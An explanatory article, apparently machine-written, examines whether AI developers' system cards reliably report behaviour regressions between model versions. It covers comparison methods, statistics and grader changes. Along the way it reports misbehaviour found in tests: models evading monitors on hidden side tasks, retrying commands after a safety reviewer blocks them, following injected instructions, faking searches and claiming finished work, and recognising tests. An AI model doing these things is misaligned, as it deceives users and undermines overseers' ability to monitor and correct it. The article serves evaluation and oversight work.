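# Self-reported behaviour trends in AI system cards, and whether the cards can be trusted to flag regressions

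## What system cards are and what counts as a regression

A system card is a report that an AI developer publishes with a new model. It describes how the developer tested the model, what risks it found and what safeguards apply when the model is in use. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, publish one with each major release; some developers call the same document a model card. Most cards compare the new model with an older one, usually on both its abilities and its behaviour, such as whether it deceives users, cheats on tasks, oversteps its instructions or helps with requests it should refuse. A regression is a change for the worse in one of these behaviours from one model to the next. People argue about how far to trust the cards because the company that would have to report a regression is also selling the model.

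### From two pages to three hundred

The format goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which proposed "short (one to two page) records" to accompany trained models. Eight of its nine authors listed Google addresses. They worried that systematic errors came to light only after a model was in use and had already hurt someone. Commercial face recognition, for instance, had failed disproportionately on darker-skinned women, and buyers had no document that would have warned them. Their template therefore included test results broken down by age, sex, skin type and similar groups, under nine headings that ran from "Model Details" to "Caveats and Recommendations". They also wrote two example cards, one for a program that detects smiles in photographs and one for a program that detects toxic comments.

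In one line of that template, under "Model Details", developers were to state which version the card described and how it differed from earlier ones, so that readers could tie known bugs to the right version. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) recounts that Mitchell and her co-authors acknowledged that a card is only as accurate as its creator is honest.

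The cards of 2026 have little in common with those examples, often not even the name. Anthropic called its document for Claude 3 a model card and had switched to "system card" by Claude Sonnet 3.7. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has 212 pages (ypyl, 2026, *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card*), and the one for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, four months later, has more than 300. The cards have no common format. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone.

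Still, the large developers cover much the same ground. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 opens with a summary of the model's ability to hack, do AI research, and help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The summary also covers how the model answers harmful or sensitive requests and how it behaves as an agent, taking actions such as running code or operating a computer. OpenAI's cards add long chapters on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) and on alignment (whether a model does what its users and developers intend).

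The developer writes the card and runs most of the tests in it, though outside organisations contribute some results. It normally publishes the card when it releases the model, but it may revise the card later, so a figure from a card needs a date. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September 2026, the day it announced the model's release, and revised it on three dates that month. One revision corrected scores that a misconfiguration had distorted on HealthBench, a set of health-related tests. Anthropic amended its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview a day after publication, in part to remove a quotation from Claude Opus 4.6 that it had credited to the new model.

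### The models by name

OpenAI numbers its model generations and, from GPT-5.6 on, gives each model within a generation a second name. GPT-6 Astra is the flagship, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are the cheaper models reported on 22 September in Riley's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters with two cheaper GPT-6 models* (2026). Anthropic sells Haiku (small and fast), Sonnet (mid-sized) and Opus (larger) models. Above these are Fable and Mythos, which are one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Fable is on general sale, while Mythos has looser limits on cybersecurity and biology and is available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. The November entries below are based on TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

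| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | | Claude Opus 4 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| September 2025 | | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| November 2025 | | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| February 2026 | | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 7 April 2026 | | Claude Mythos Preview |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | |
| April to June 2026 | | Claude Opus 4.7, then Opus 4.8 |
| 9 June 2026 | | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
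| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra) | |
| 30 June 2026 | | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| 24 July 2026 | | Claude Opus 5 |
| 1 September 2026 | | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | |
| 22 September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Late September 2026 | | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| October 2026 | | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| 9 November 2026 | | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
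| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | |

OpenAI also released intermediate versions between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

### What goes into a comparison

The predecessor is the earlier model against which a card compares the new one. The developer chooses it, and that choice can determine whether the new model counts as a regression. In the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls the model a "slight regression on overall misaligned behavior" compared with Opus 5, but an improvement over Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. (Misaligned behaviour is behaviour that goes against what users or developers intend, such as deception, cheating on a task or exceeding authorization.) A reader who saw only the comparison with Mythos 5, the model whose name Mythos 5.1 inherits, would have seen only an improvement.

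The same model name can also refer to different versions. Developers save many versions of a model during training, called snapshots, and keep changing the model after launch. In August 2026, OpenAI updated its GPT-5.6 documentation to cover a revised model that kept the old name in ChatGPT. In the Astra card, OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions than those it tested at launch. "GPT-5.6 Sol" may therefore refer to different snapshots in different cards.

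Capability tests measure what a model can do when it tries, and propensity tests measure what it tends to do. Regressions in behaviour concern propensity, and the two kinds of test call for different conditions. For its August update, OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings that users get, because most use is close to those settings, and ran the capability tests at maximum effort to find the limit of what the model can do. Some tests measure both. Anthropic (2026), on a page of summaries called the Transparency Hub, describes a test in which a model tries to carry out a harmful side task without a monitoring program catching it. Under one set of conditions, Claude Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time and Opus 5.5 succeeded 49%. Haiku scored low partly because it sometimes declined to try, which is propensity, and partly because the monitor caught most of its attempts, which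 is closer to a lack of skill.

Those conditions included hiding the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts. When the monitor could read that reasoning, Haiku 5.5 almost never succeeded. Developers rely on the chain of thought to learn why a model did something, so a model whose reasoning reveals less is harder to check, however it behaves.

Most of these tests use a grader, a program (usually another AI model) that labels each response as acceptable or not. For Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had a second model review them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. Sonnet 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 on seven of the eight. Other methods include automated behavioural audits, in which one AI model probes another across many conversations, and deployment simulations, which replay past real conversations with the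 new model.

Some differences between two models' results are noise. On a set of election questions, Haiku 5.5 refused one of 300 legitimate requests (0.33%) and Haiku 4.5 refused none. Anthropic rightly puts this difference within the margin of error. In the Astra card, OpenAI similarly describes a "regression on hate" in tests with images as not statistically significant. A model with such a result may still have become slightly worse, because the data are not enough to distinguish a small worsening from chance. This happens more often with small test sets than with large ones.

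### Twice as often, and still rare

Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.05% of conversations and its successor in 0.1%. The rate has doubled in relative terms and risen by 0.05 percentage points in absolute terms, which is one extra bad conversation in every 2,000. Both descriptions are correct, but a developer who wants to avoid alarming readers will prefer the second. Over a million conversations, though, the number of bad ones rises from 500 to 1,000.

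The relative figure is the better guide to whether training is pushing a behaviour in the wrong direction, since a rate that doubles with every release does not stay small. Users and regulators need the absolute figure to judge harm today. Cards often give only one of the two. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic puts certain attempts to get round safeguards at fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, but readers can't tell from that figure alone whether the rate rose. The scores for the eight misleading behaviours are a weaker guide to absolute rates, because the grader scored each behaviour even in sessions where it was unlikely to arise. Anthropic therefore advises using them mainly to compare models with each other.

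The same change can also look smaller or larger depending on whether a developer reports harmless responses or failures. On single requests that could reinforce disordered eating, sent through Anthropic's API, Opus 5 gave a harmless response 96.89% of the time and Opus 5.5 95.64%. The rate of harmless responses fell by 1.25 percentage points, while the failure rate rose by 40%, from 3.11% to 4.36%.

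### Four ways to miss a regression

A model can get worse without a reader of its card finding out, and this can happen in four ways.

The developer may never have measured the behaviour, since even a 300-page card covers only the behaviours that somebody thought to test. When Mamirov and colleagues scored the public documentation of 50 models for completeness, the documentation lost more points on deception than on any other subject. But AI models did the scoring, and the finding applies more to small developers than to the leading ones, several of which scored around 80% overall.

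The developer may have measured the model's behaviour badly. The HealthBench error in the Astra card is a mild case because OpenAI found the misconfiguration and published the correction 19 days after release. A harder case is a model that recognises a test and behaves better than it would in ordinary use, because every figure can then be computed correctly and still be misleading.

A developer may have measured a behaviour and not published the result. Outsiders can hardly ever prove this, since a result left out of a card looks the same as a test that nobody ran, but they can see how much context published reports leave out. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, written by developers and outside testers, on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for stating what the testers evaluated, 0.35 for stating what access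 they had, and 0.15 for stating how they were chosen and paid. These reports predate the long cards of 2026, so current ones may score higher or lower.

The developer may instead have published the result where few people would notice it, or in words that play it down. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, makes this charge in its review, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The card includes a finding by the UK government's AI testing institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. It also records declines in resistance to prompt injection (malicious instructions planted in material the model reads) and in the handling of self-harm risks. The reviewers say Anthropic reported all this "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". They also found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation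 for GPT-5.5.

The placement of disclosed regressions varies a good deal even within one company. In its list of the six most important facts about GPT-5.6, OpenAI disclosed that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, but partway through an item that begins with cybersecurity capability. For Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports in a separate numbered point that monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, had decreased since GPT-5.6 Sol.

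The following sections test the cards against these four possibilities. Laws in some places now require developers to publish certain information, which is mostly relevant to the third possibility.

### Three questions about trust

Whether a card can be trusted involves three questions that can have different answers: whether its numbers are true, whether they are complete, and whether they support the developer's conclusion.

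The usual problem with judging whether a system card is accurate is that outsiders cannot check it. Simula's reviewers found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because these depended on internal testing frameworks, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. They found similar practices across the industry. Results that outsiders cannot reproduce may well be right, and the reviewers did not allege deliberate falsification.

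Completeness is a separate matter, and it can vary within a single developer's disclosures. The same reviewers credited Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI or Google about contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes questions or answers from the tests used to evaluate it. They also noted that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about it.

A system card's conclusion can claim more than its numbers support, even when those numbers are true and complete. OpenAI's headline claim for Astra is that it is "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol, based partly on a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. Six days after release, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of limitations. It cautioned that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable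 across settings, and that readers should weigh it alongside the remaining failures, the signs that the model can recognise a test, and the limits of monitoring.

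## How developers measure a change in behaviour between two models

A developer tests whether a new model behaves worse than its predecessor by putting both in the same situations and counting how often each misbehaves. The situations can be hard requests from a fixed list, scenarios that the developer or another AI model invents, or real conversations from earlier use. The choice of situations largely determines which regressions the developer can detect.

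### Fixed sets of hard prompts

The simplest method is to give both models the same difficult requests and have a grader mark the replies. OpenAI builds its main list of requests from real conversations that its existing models handled poorly. It runs the test without ChatGPT's filters and other safeguards, so the score reflects the model alone. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports this score as the share of replies that did not break the company's content policies.

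Such lists can be short. On requests for gory content, GPT-5.5 scored 0.800 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.708. The scores of all seven models compared are multiples of 1/65, so the list probably had 65 requests, which would mean GPT-5.5 failed 13 and Sol failed 19. Two equally well-behaved models would differ by at least that much about three times in ten. The cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra failed 26, and chance would produce a gap that large from GPT-5.5 only about one time in fifty.

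Testing on a list of past failures also favours the new model. Suppose two models each fail on 1% of all requests, but on different ones. On a list of the older model's failures, the older model will fail every time and the newer one hardly ever, though neither is better. In the Astra card, OpenAI similarly says that lower scores are expected from earlier GPT models on a set of jailbreaks that attacker programs devised against them. A falling score on such a list is therefore stronger evidence of a regression than a rising score is of an improvement.

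Scores on hard prompts are also a poor guide to ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, compared these scores with how often the same models broke content policies in real ChatGPT traffic. Over three launches, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, 13 of the rates in real traffic changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. The scores moved in the right direction for seven of the 13, about as many as chance would predict. Three of the six misses concerned extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, but the rate in real use went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5 to 2.0 for GPT-5.1, 0.8 for GPT-5.2 and 4.6 for GPT-5.4.

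### Constructed scenarios and automated audits

Some misbehaviour, such as bypassing a security control, arises only when a control blocks the model from finishing its task. Developers write these situations themselves, along with a rule for what counts as a failure.

One of OpenAI's scenarios for Astra involves Auto-review, a feature of its coding agent Codex in which a second model blocks commands that look unsafe. The scenario begins just after Auto-review has blocked a command. The model passes if it stops or finds a safer way to do the job, and fails if it retries nearly the same command or exploits a flaw in the setup. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI wrote the scenario after it had finished training Astra, so Astra could not have been trained on it.

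The absolute rates in these tests mean little because they depend on how hard the designer tried to elicit the behaviour. In another scenario, an agent on a browsing task finds a message board full of instructions to misbehave, and OpenAI repeatedly revised the scenario until it elicited the behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of samples and Astra in 0%, which is useful for comparing the two models but doesn't show how often Sol would misbehave in ordinary use. Models can also usually distinguish tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use.

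Because writing scenarios by hand is slow, automated behavioural audits leave most of the work to AI models. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to explore. An "auditor" model turns it into a conversation with the model under test, playing the user and inventing the tools and their results as it goes. A "judge" model then reads the transcript and scores it for misaligned behaviour. *Petri* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of its open-source tool for such audits, reports running 111 seed instructions on 14 leading models. The behaviours the audits drew out included deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with human misuse. Anthropic has since used the tool to help assess every Claude model from Sonnet 4.5 on.

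Petri is also used outside Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute used its own version on Astra to simulate difficult hacking exercises in which the model appeared to have internet access. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Petri builds on Inspect, a testing framework from the institute.

The auditor improvises, which makes it harder to compare two models. Because the auditor responds to whatever the model under test has just written, two models that start from the same seed can end up in quite different conversations, and some of the difference in their scores is due to luck. A developer can reduce the effect of luck by running each seed many times, but 111 seeds still cover only 111 kinds of situation, even if each is run a hundred times. The auditor, the judge and the seeds also have to stay the same for both models, or a change in the score may come from a change in the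 test.

### Deployment simulation

Deployment simulation takes its situations from real use. OpenAI included experimental results from it in the cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. For ordinary chat it works like this:

1. OpenAI picks conversations at random from recent traffic with the old model and strips out account details and other identifying information.
2. It cuts each conversation off just after one of the user's messages, which removes the old model's reply and everything that followed.
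3. The new model writes its own reply to that message.
4. A grader checks the reply for each behaviour on a fixed list, and an automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not on the list yet.
5. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

The forecast for a behaviour is the share of simulated replies that show it. If graders flag 9 replies in 100,000, OpenAI expects about 9 in 100,000 after release.

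OpenAI prefers to compare two models by simulating both. For the GPT-5.6 card, it simulated GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's past traffic, so any flaw in the simulation that affects both models equally cancels out. The GPT-5.5 simulation also serves as a check on the method, because OpenAI already knew how often the real GPT-5.5 had misbehaved. The simulated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

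Coding agents are harder to simulate because an agent may call its tools hundreds of times in one task, reading files, running programs and sending requests over a network. By the time of the simulation, the files have changed. OpenAI also cannot safely run an unreleased model on live systems, since it might do the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore uses another AI model, the tool simulator, to generate the tools' responses. The simulator can consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services. It can also actually run some commands inside the copied code.

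To test how convincing the simulations were, Williams and colleagues showed a judge model pairs of endings to the same coding session, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time with none of the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is close to chance. The simulation in the Astra card was somewhat less convincing, at 42.6%.

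### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues checked the chat version against about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models and 20 behaviours. For GPT-5.4, they pre-registered their forecasts, filing them publicly before looking at the outcomes. For the other launches, they made the forecasts retrospectively.

The forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were typically close, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Graders had found false claims about tool results in 65 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2. The simulation predicted a rate of 198 for GPT-5.4, which would have warned a developer of a serious regression, and the actual rate was 207.

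But OpenAI warns that the largest errors can be roughly ten times bigger. The worst one for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The simulation forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, a 21-fold error. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a large fall in a behaviour that in fact became about three times as common.

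For a system card, the direction of a change matters most. When a real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%). These cases cover only disallowed content and come from three launches, two of which the researchers analysed in retrospect. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true success rates that fit the data reasonably well) runs from about 64% to nearly 100%. The success rate was 84% when misaligned behaviours were included, and 20 out of 27 for disallowed content when small changes were counted too. The one miss among the 13 was a regression. The simulation forecast that GPT-5.2 would produce disallowed sexual content less often than GPT-5.1, but the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies.

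Simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 12 times, compared with 7 for the hard prompts. It did less well against the assumption that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, simulation was closer to the actual rate than this assumption on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but no better on average. This is partly because many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, simulation was closer on eight.

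The GPT-5.4 forecasts were pre-registered, but the published accuracy figures come from a revised set filed after the model's release. The researchers filed the first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and filed the revised set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The first set beat neither the lazy assumption nor the hard prompts by a statistically significant margin.

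Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT setup. Williams and colleagues estimate that the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences, and they report having since fixed what they think was the main cause. That is plausible, but the next check is missing because, by the time of the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI had changed the simulation too much to fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with GPT-5.5's actual behaviour.

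### 34 flags against 73

As evidence that Astra is better aligned, OpenAI cites a simulation based on 54,218 past Codex tasks from inside the company. Astra and Sol each produced a new final turn for every task, and a monitor graded the severity of each result from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times at severity 3 or higher, and Sol 73 times.

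Astra drew flags on 34 of 54,218 tasks (0.063%, or about one in 1,600), and Sol drew them on 73 of 54,218 (0.135%, or about one in 740). Astra therefore drew 53% fewer flags, a difference of about seven tasks in every 10,000.

With counts this small, chance could noticeably affect the ratio. The usual way to allow for this is to work with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error for rare events is close to √(1/34 + 1/73) = 0.208. The logarithm of 0.466 is −0.764. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives −1.171 and −0.357, which convert back to ratios of 0.31 and 0.70. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is therefore 30% to 69%, which excludes no reduction.

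The calculation treats the two sets of results as independent, although both models worked on the same tasks. Using the same tasks avoids a bias that can arise in real use, where people may give a newer model harder or riskier work and so make it look worse than it is. Accounting for the pairing can also narrow the interval. If some tasks provoke misbehaviour in any model, both models will be flagged on them, and those shared flags don't help show which model is better. OpenAI gives only the totals, so the number of tasks on which both models were flagged is unknown. The interval would shrink to between 0.32 and 0.67 if that number were ten and stay at 0.31 to 0.70 if it were zero, so the wider range is the cautious one.

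OpenAI repeated the comparison with the cheaper GPT-6 Sol, which was flagged 42 times on 50,319 tasks, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The same calculation gives a ratio of 0.64 and an interval from 0.43 to 0.94, so this improvement is less certain. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was almost the same in both comparisons, 0.135% and 0.131%, which suggests the measurement is fairly stable.

None of these intervals accounts for mistakes by the monitor. If it misses the same share of both models' misbehaviour, both rates are too low but the ratio is still right. If it misses a larger share of Astra's, the ratio is too low. Astra's advantage would disappear if the monitor caught all of Sol's severe misbehaviour and just under half of Astra's. The monitor relies on the model's chain of thought and Astra is less monitorable, so it could well miss a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour.

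### What zero flags can show

Neither model drew a flag at severity 4, the level for behaviour that belongs to a broader misaligned plan, but the true rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no flags in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. Here n is 54,218, so OpenAI can be 95% confident that Astra would draw severity-4 flags on fewer than about one in 18,000 tasks of this kind, or about 55 in a million.

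The ceiling is the same for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the two zeros are very weak evidence of which model is safer at this level. Even if the true rate had risen tenfold, from one in a million with Sol to one in 100,000 with Astra, the most likely result would still have been no flags for either. The ceiling also holds only if the monitor would detect such a plan. OpenAI has seen it give a severity-4 flag only by mistake or in artificial cases that test the monitor.

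### Significance and false alarms

A card may compare two models on twenty or more behaviours, so the developer needs a rule for separating real changes from noise. For the simulations in the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both models had the same true rate. It counted a change as significant when that probability was below 0.1, and did not correct for the number of comparisons.

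If a developer tests 20 behaviours, the number Williams and colleagues tracked, and none has changed between two models, it should expect about two false alarms, because each test has up to a one in ten chance of producing one. On average, one would be a false regression and the other a false improvement. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The figures are somewhat lower for very rare behaviours, since Fisher's test is conservative when counts are small.

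OpenAI reported four statistically significant changes for GPT-5.6 Sol in chat. Disallowed sexual content rose, and poor mental-health responses, concealed uncertainty and false claims of finished work fell. One or two of these changes could easily be due to chance, and the test can't be used to identify which ones.

A stricter rule, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 behaviours, a change would count only if its p-value were below 0.005. False alarms would be uncommon, but OpenAI would miss more real regressions. The looser rule is better for spotting regressions, because a false alarm only leads to a closer look. It is harder to defend for improvements, because false alarms end up in the card as real improvements.

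### Which regressions each method can catch

Simulation works best for misbehaviour that is fairly common in ordinary use. Under the GPT-5.6 card's rule, a developer needs about 20 incidents from the older model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a behaviour has doubled in frequency. That takes 20,000 replies from each model if the behaviour occurs once in 1,000 replies, and two million from each if it occurs once in 100,000. OpenAI says that its simulations could not be expected to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. The samples for three of the four models it studied held about 200,000 conversations each, so an event that rare would have turned up about once in each sample.

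Developers need constructed scenarios to measure rare but severe misbehaviour, in which they can present the same temptation hundreds of times. These scenarios catch a regression only if somebody has thought of the right temptation. Fixed lists of test cases are narrower still, but they work well for checking that an old problem has not come back. OpenAI uses one to check that jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing no longer work.

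Developers can't count misbehaviour that nobody has thought of, so they have to search for it. Nobody had anticipated calculator hacking when it first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later found that an automated audit of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have revealed it before release. This is encouraging, but it is a single case involving a relatively common behaviour. An audit with Petri might also find new misbehaviour if one of the seed instructions leads near it.

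OpenAI's chat simulation regenerates only one reply per conversation, so it could miss a model that starts well and gets worse over twenty turns. Automated audits hold whole conversations and are better suited to catching this. Early experiments with more turns in the simulation did not noticeably improve its forecasts. The simulation also relies on old conversations, which may not cover the new things people try with a more capable model.

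The chat simulations leave out some users and models. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, traffic through OpenAI's programming interface and conversations with attached files. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI simulated only Sol, so only other tests could have revealed a regression limited to the cheaper Terra or Luna.

A total can also hide a regression in one category. In the coding simulation, milder flags (severity 1 or 2) were less frequent too, appearing on 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But flags for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys, became more frequent.

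## Why figures from successive cards are often not comparable

Within one card, a developer can test two models on the same requests with the same grader. To follow a behaviour over a year, a reader has to compare figures from several cards, and those figures can differ for reasons unrelated to the models. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI warns that scores from outside its main table "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with those in it, because its policies, graders and test data change over time. Each of OpenAI's cards repeats scores for several older models, so readers can check how much these changes affect the scores.

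### The predecessor's score can change after launch

OpenAI compares a new model with the latest version of its predecessor. This is reasonable because people are using that version, but its score may no longer match the one OpenAI published at launch. GPT-5.5 was the new model in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, and the predecessor in the GPT-5.6 card, from July. The two cards share eleven tests of harmful replies to difficult requests, and GPT-5.5's score fell by more than three points on six of them between April and July.

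| Share of acceptable replies | GPT-5.5, April card | GPT-5.5, July card | GPT-5.6 Sol, July card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.979 | 0.940 | 0.934 |
| Self-harm | 0.959 | 0.917 | 0.945 |
| Gore | 0.846 | 0.800 | 0.708 |
| Mental health, simulated user | 0.981 | 0.820 | 0.991 |
| Emotional reliance, simulated user | 0.981 | 0.915 | 0.953 |
| Self-harm, simulated user | 0.937 | 0.868 | 0.856 |

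Whether Sol looks worse than GPT-5.5 often depends on whether it is compared with GPT-5.5's April or July figures. On violent illicit behaviour (requests for help with violent crime), Sol failed 6.6% of the time, about three times GPT-5.5's April rate of 2.1% but only slightly above its July rate of 6.0%. On emotional reliance (users becoming dependent on the model), Sol's result is worse than GPT-5.5's April figure but better than its July one.

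OpenAI says such values "may vary slightly" from those at launch, but GPT-5.5's failure rate in the simulated mental-health conversations rose from 1.9% to 18.0%. A stricter test probably doesn't explain the increase. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, includes scores on the same test for two fast models, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant. When OpenAI published new scores for both in August, each had changed by less than two points.

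So either the July snapshot of GPT-5.5 handled these conversations much worse than the launch snapshot, or something went wrong in one of the runs. If the snapshot did get worse, GPT-5.5 regressed substantially without a change of name, and OpenAI did not report this as a regression. The July card includes the low score only as a baseline, which makes Sol's 0.991 look like a big improvement.

Three older models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, have the same scores in April and July on all eleven tests, to three decimal places. OpenAI says its tests are subject to some variation, so new runs would almost certainly have changed a few of those 33 figures. OpenAI probably copied the scores from earlier cards. If so, the July tables mix old measurements of these three models with new measurements of the rest.

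### Changed graders and test conditions

The Instant models also provide the best evidence that the tests themselves changed. In August, OpenAI listed the original GPT-5.5 Instant separately from its May and June updates, so that column should refer to the same model as the May card. Yet its score on hateful content rose from 0.827 in May to 1.000 in August, and GPT-5.3 Instant's rose from 0.904 to 1.000. The newer model's apparent regression in May was not statistically significant, and it did not appear in the August results.

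In self-harm conversations with a simulated user, GPT-5.3 Instant scored higher than the other model in May (0.924 to 0.913) but lower in August (0.816 to 0.839). Both models failed about twice as often in August, which suggests a stricter grader or a more demanding simulated user. A difference of one or two points on this test means little if re-scoring can reverse it.

A developer can also change the conditions of a test while keeping its name. One of OpenAI's tests measures whether a coding agent avoids overwriting a user's work. In earlier cards, OpenAI gave the models extra instructions to be careful, as it did in the released product. For GPT-5.6, it trained the model to be careful and dropped the instructions. GPT-5.5 scored 0.90 in April and 0.88 in July, and Sol scored 0.83. OpenAI does not say whether GPT-5.5 had the extra instructions in the July run. If it did, Sol's score may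 be lower partly because Sol did not have them.

### Merged and added categories

In April, OpenAI tested models separately on hate and harassment. In May it merged the two tests because they overlapped, and the July table has a single row called "Hate". That row appears to compare three models on the old hate test with four models on the merged one. GPT-5.4 scores 0.943 in the row, the same as its score on the old hate test, and it had scored only 0.790 on harassment. GPT-5.5's higher score of 1.000 may therefore not show an improvement.

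A grading problem had also affected GPT-5.5's old hate score of 0.868. In a note to the April card, OpenAI attributed the low score to requests to translate text with disallowed content, though its policies permit such translation. OpenAI may have fixed the problem when it merged the tests. Either way, the rise from 0.943 to 1.000 is no evidence that GPT-5.5 handles hate better than GPT-5.4. OpenAI also renamed its "violence" test "gore" without changing the test.

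The figures on coding agents are even harder to compare. In April, OpenAI found severity-3 misbehaviour, the kind a reasonable user would strongly object to, in 0.01% of simulated sessions for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The September rates, which cover severity 3 or higher, were 0.135% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.063% for Astra. Treating these figures as one series would put Sol's rate at more than 13 times that of GPT-5.5, and Astra's at about six times.

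Misbehaviour rates from successive OpenAI cards do not reliably show whether behaviour has changed. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI describes its severity levels as "similar but not directly comparable" to those in earlier cards. For Astra, OpenAI then raised the number of misbehaviour categories it tracks from 6 to 11. More categories give the monitor more reasons to flag a session, so the rate can rise even if the model behaves as before. OpenAI also replayed a different set of tasks each time.

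This prevents a comparison over two releases, but not within a card, where both models face the same monitor on the same tasks. Sol drew more severity-3 flags than GPT-5.5, and Astra drew 53% fewer than Sol. If those ratios carry over from one set of tasks to another, Astra's rate is lower than GPT-5.5's only if Sol's was less than about 2.1 times GPT-5.5's (1 ÷ 0.466). Running GPT-5.5 on the September tasks as well would have allowed a direct comparison.

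### Forecasts from a changed simulation

OpenAI's forecasts of behaviour in ordinary chat have the same weakness. In April, OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies (56 in 100,000) would break its harassment policy. In July, it estimated 8.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader with both cards might conclude that the rate of harassing replies had fallen by a factor of 6.5.

But in July OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 with the new method, and harassment was not among the significant differences between the two models. A real 6.5-fold drop in harassment would almost certainly have been significant, so most of the fall must come from the changes to the simulation. Those changes also kept OpenAI from fairly checking its April forecasts, but it promises to prioritise such checks for future cards.

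### The Connectors test

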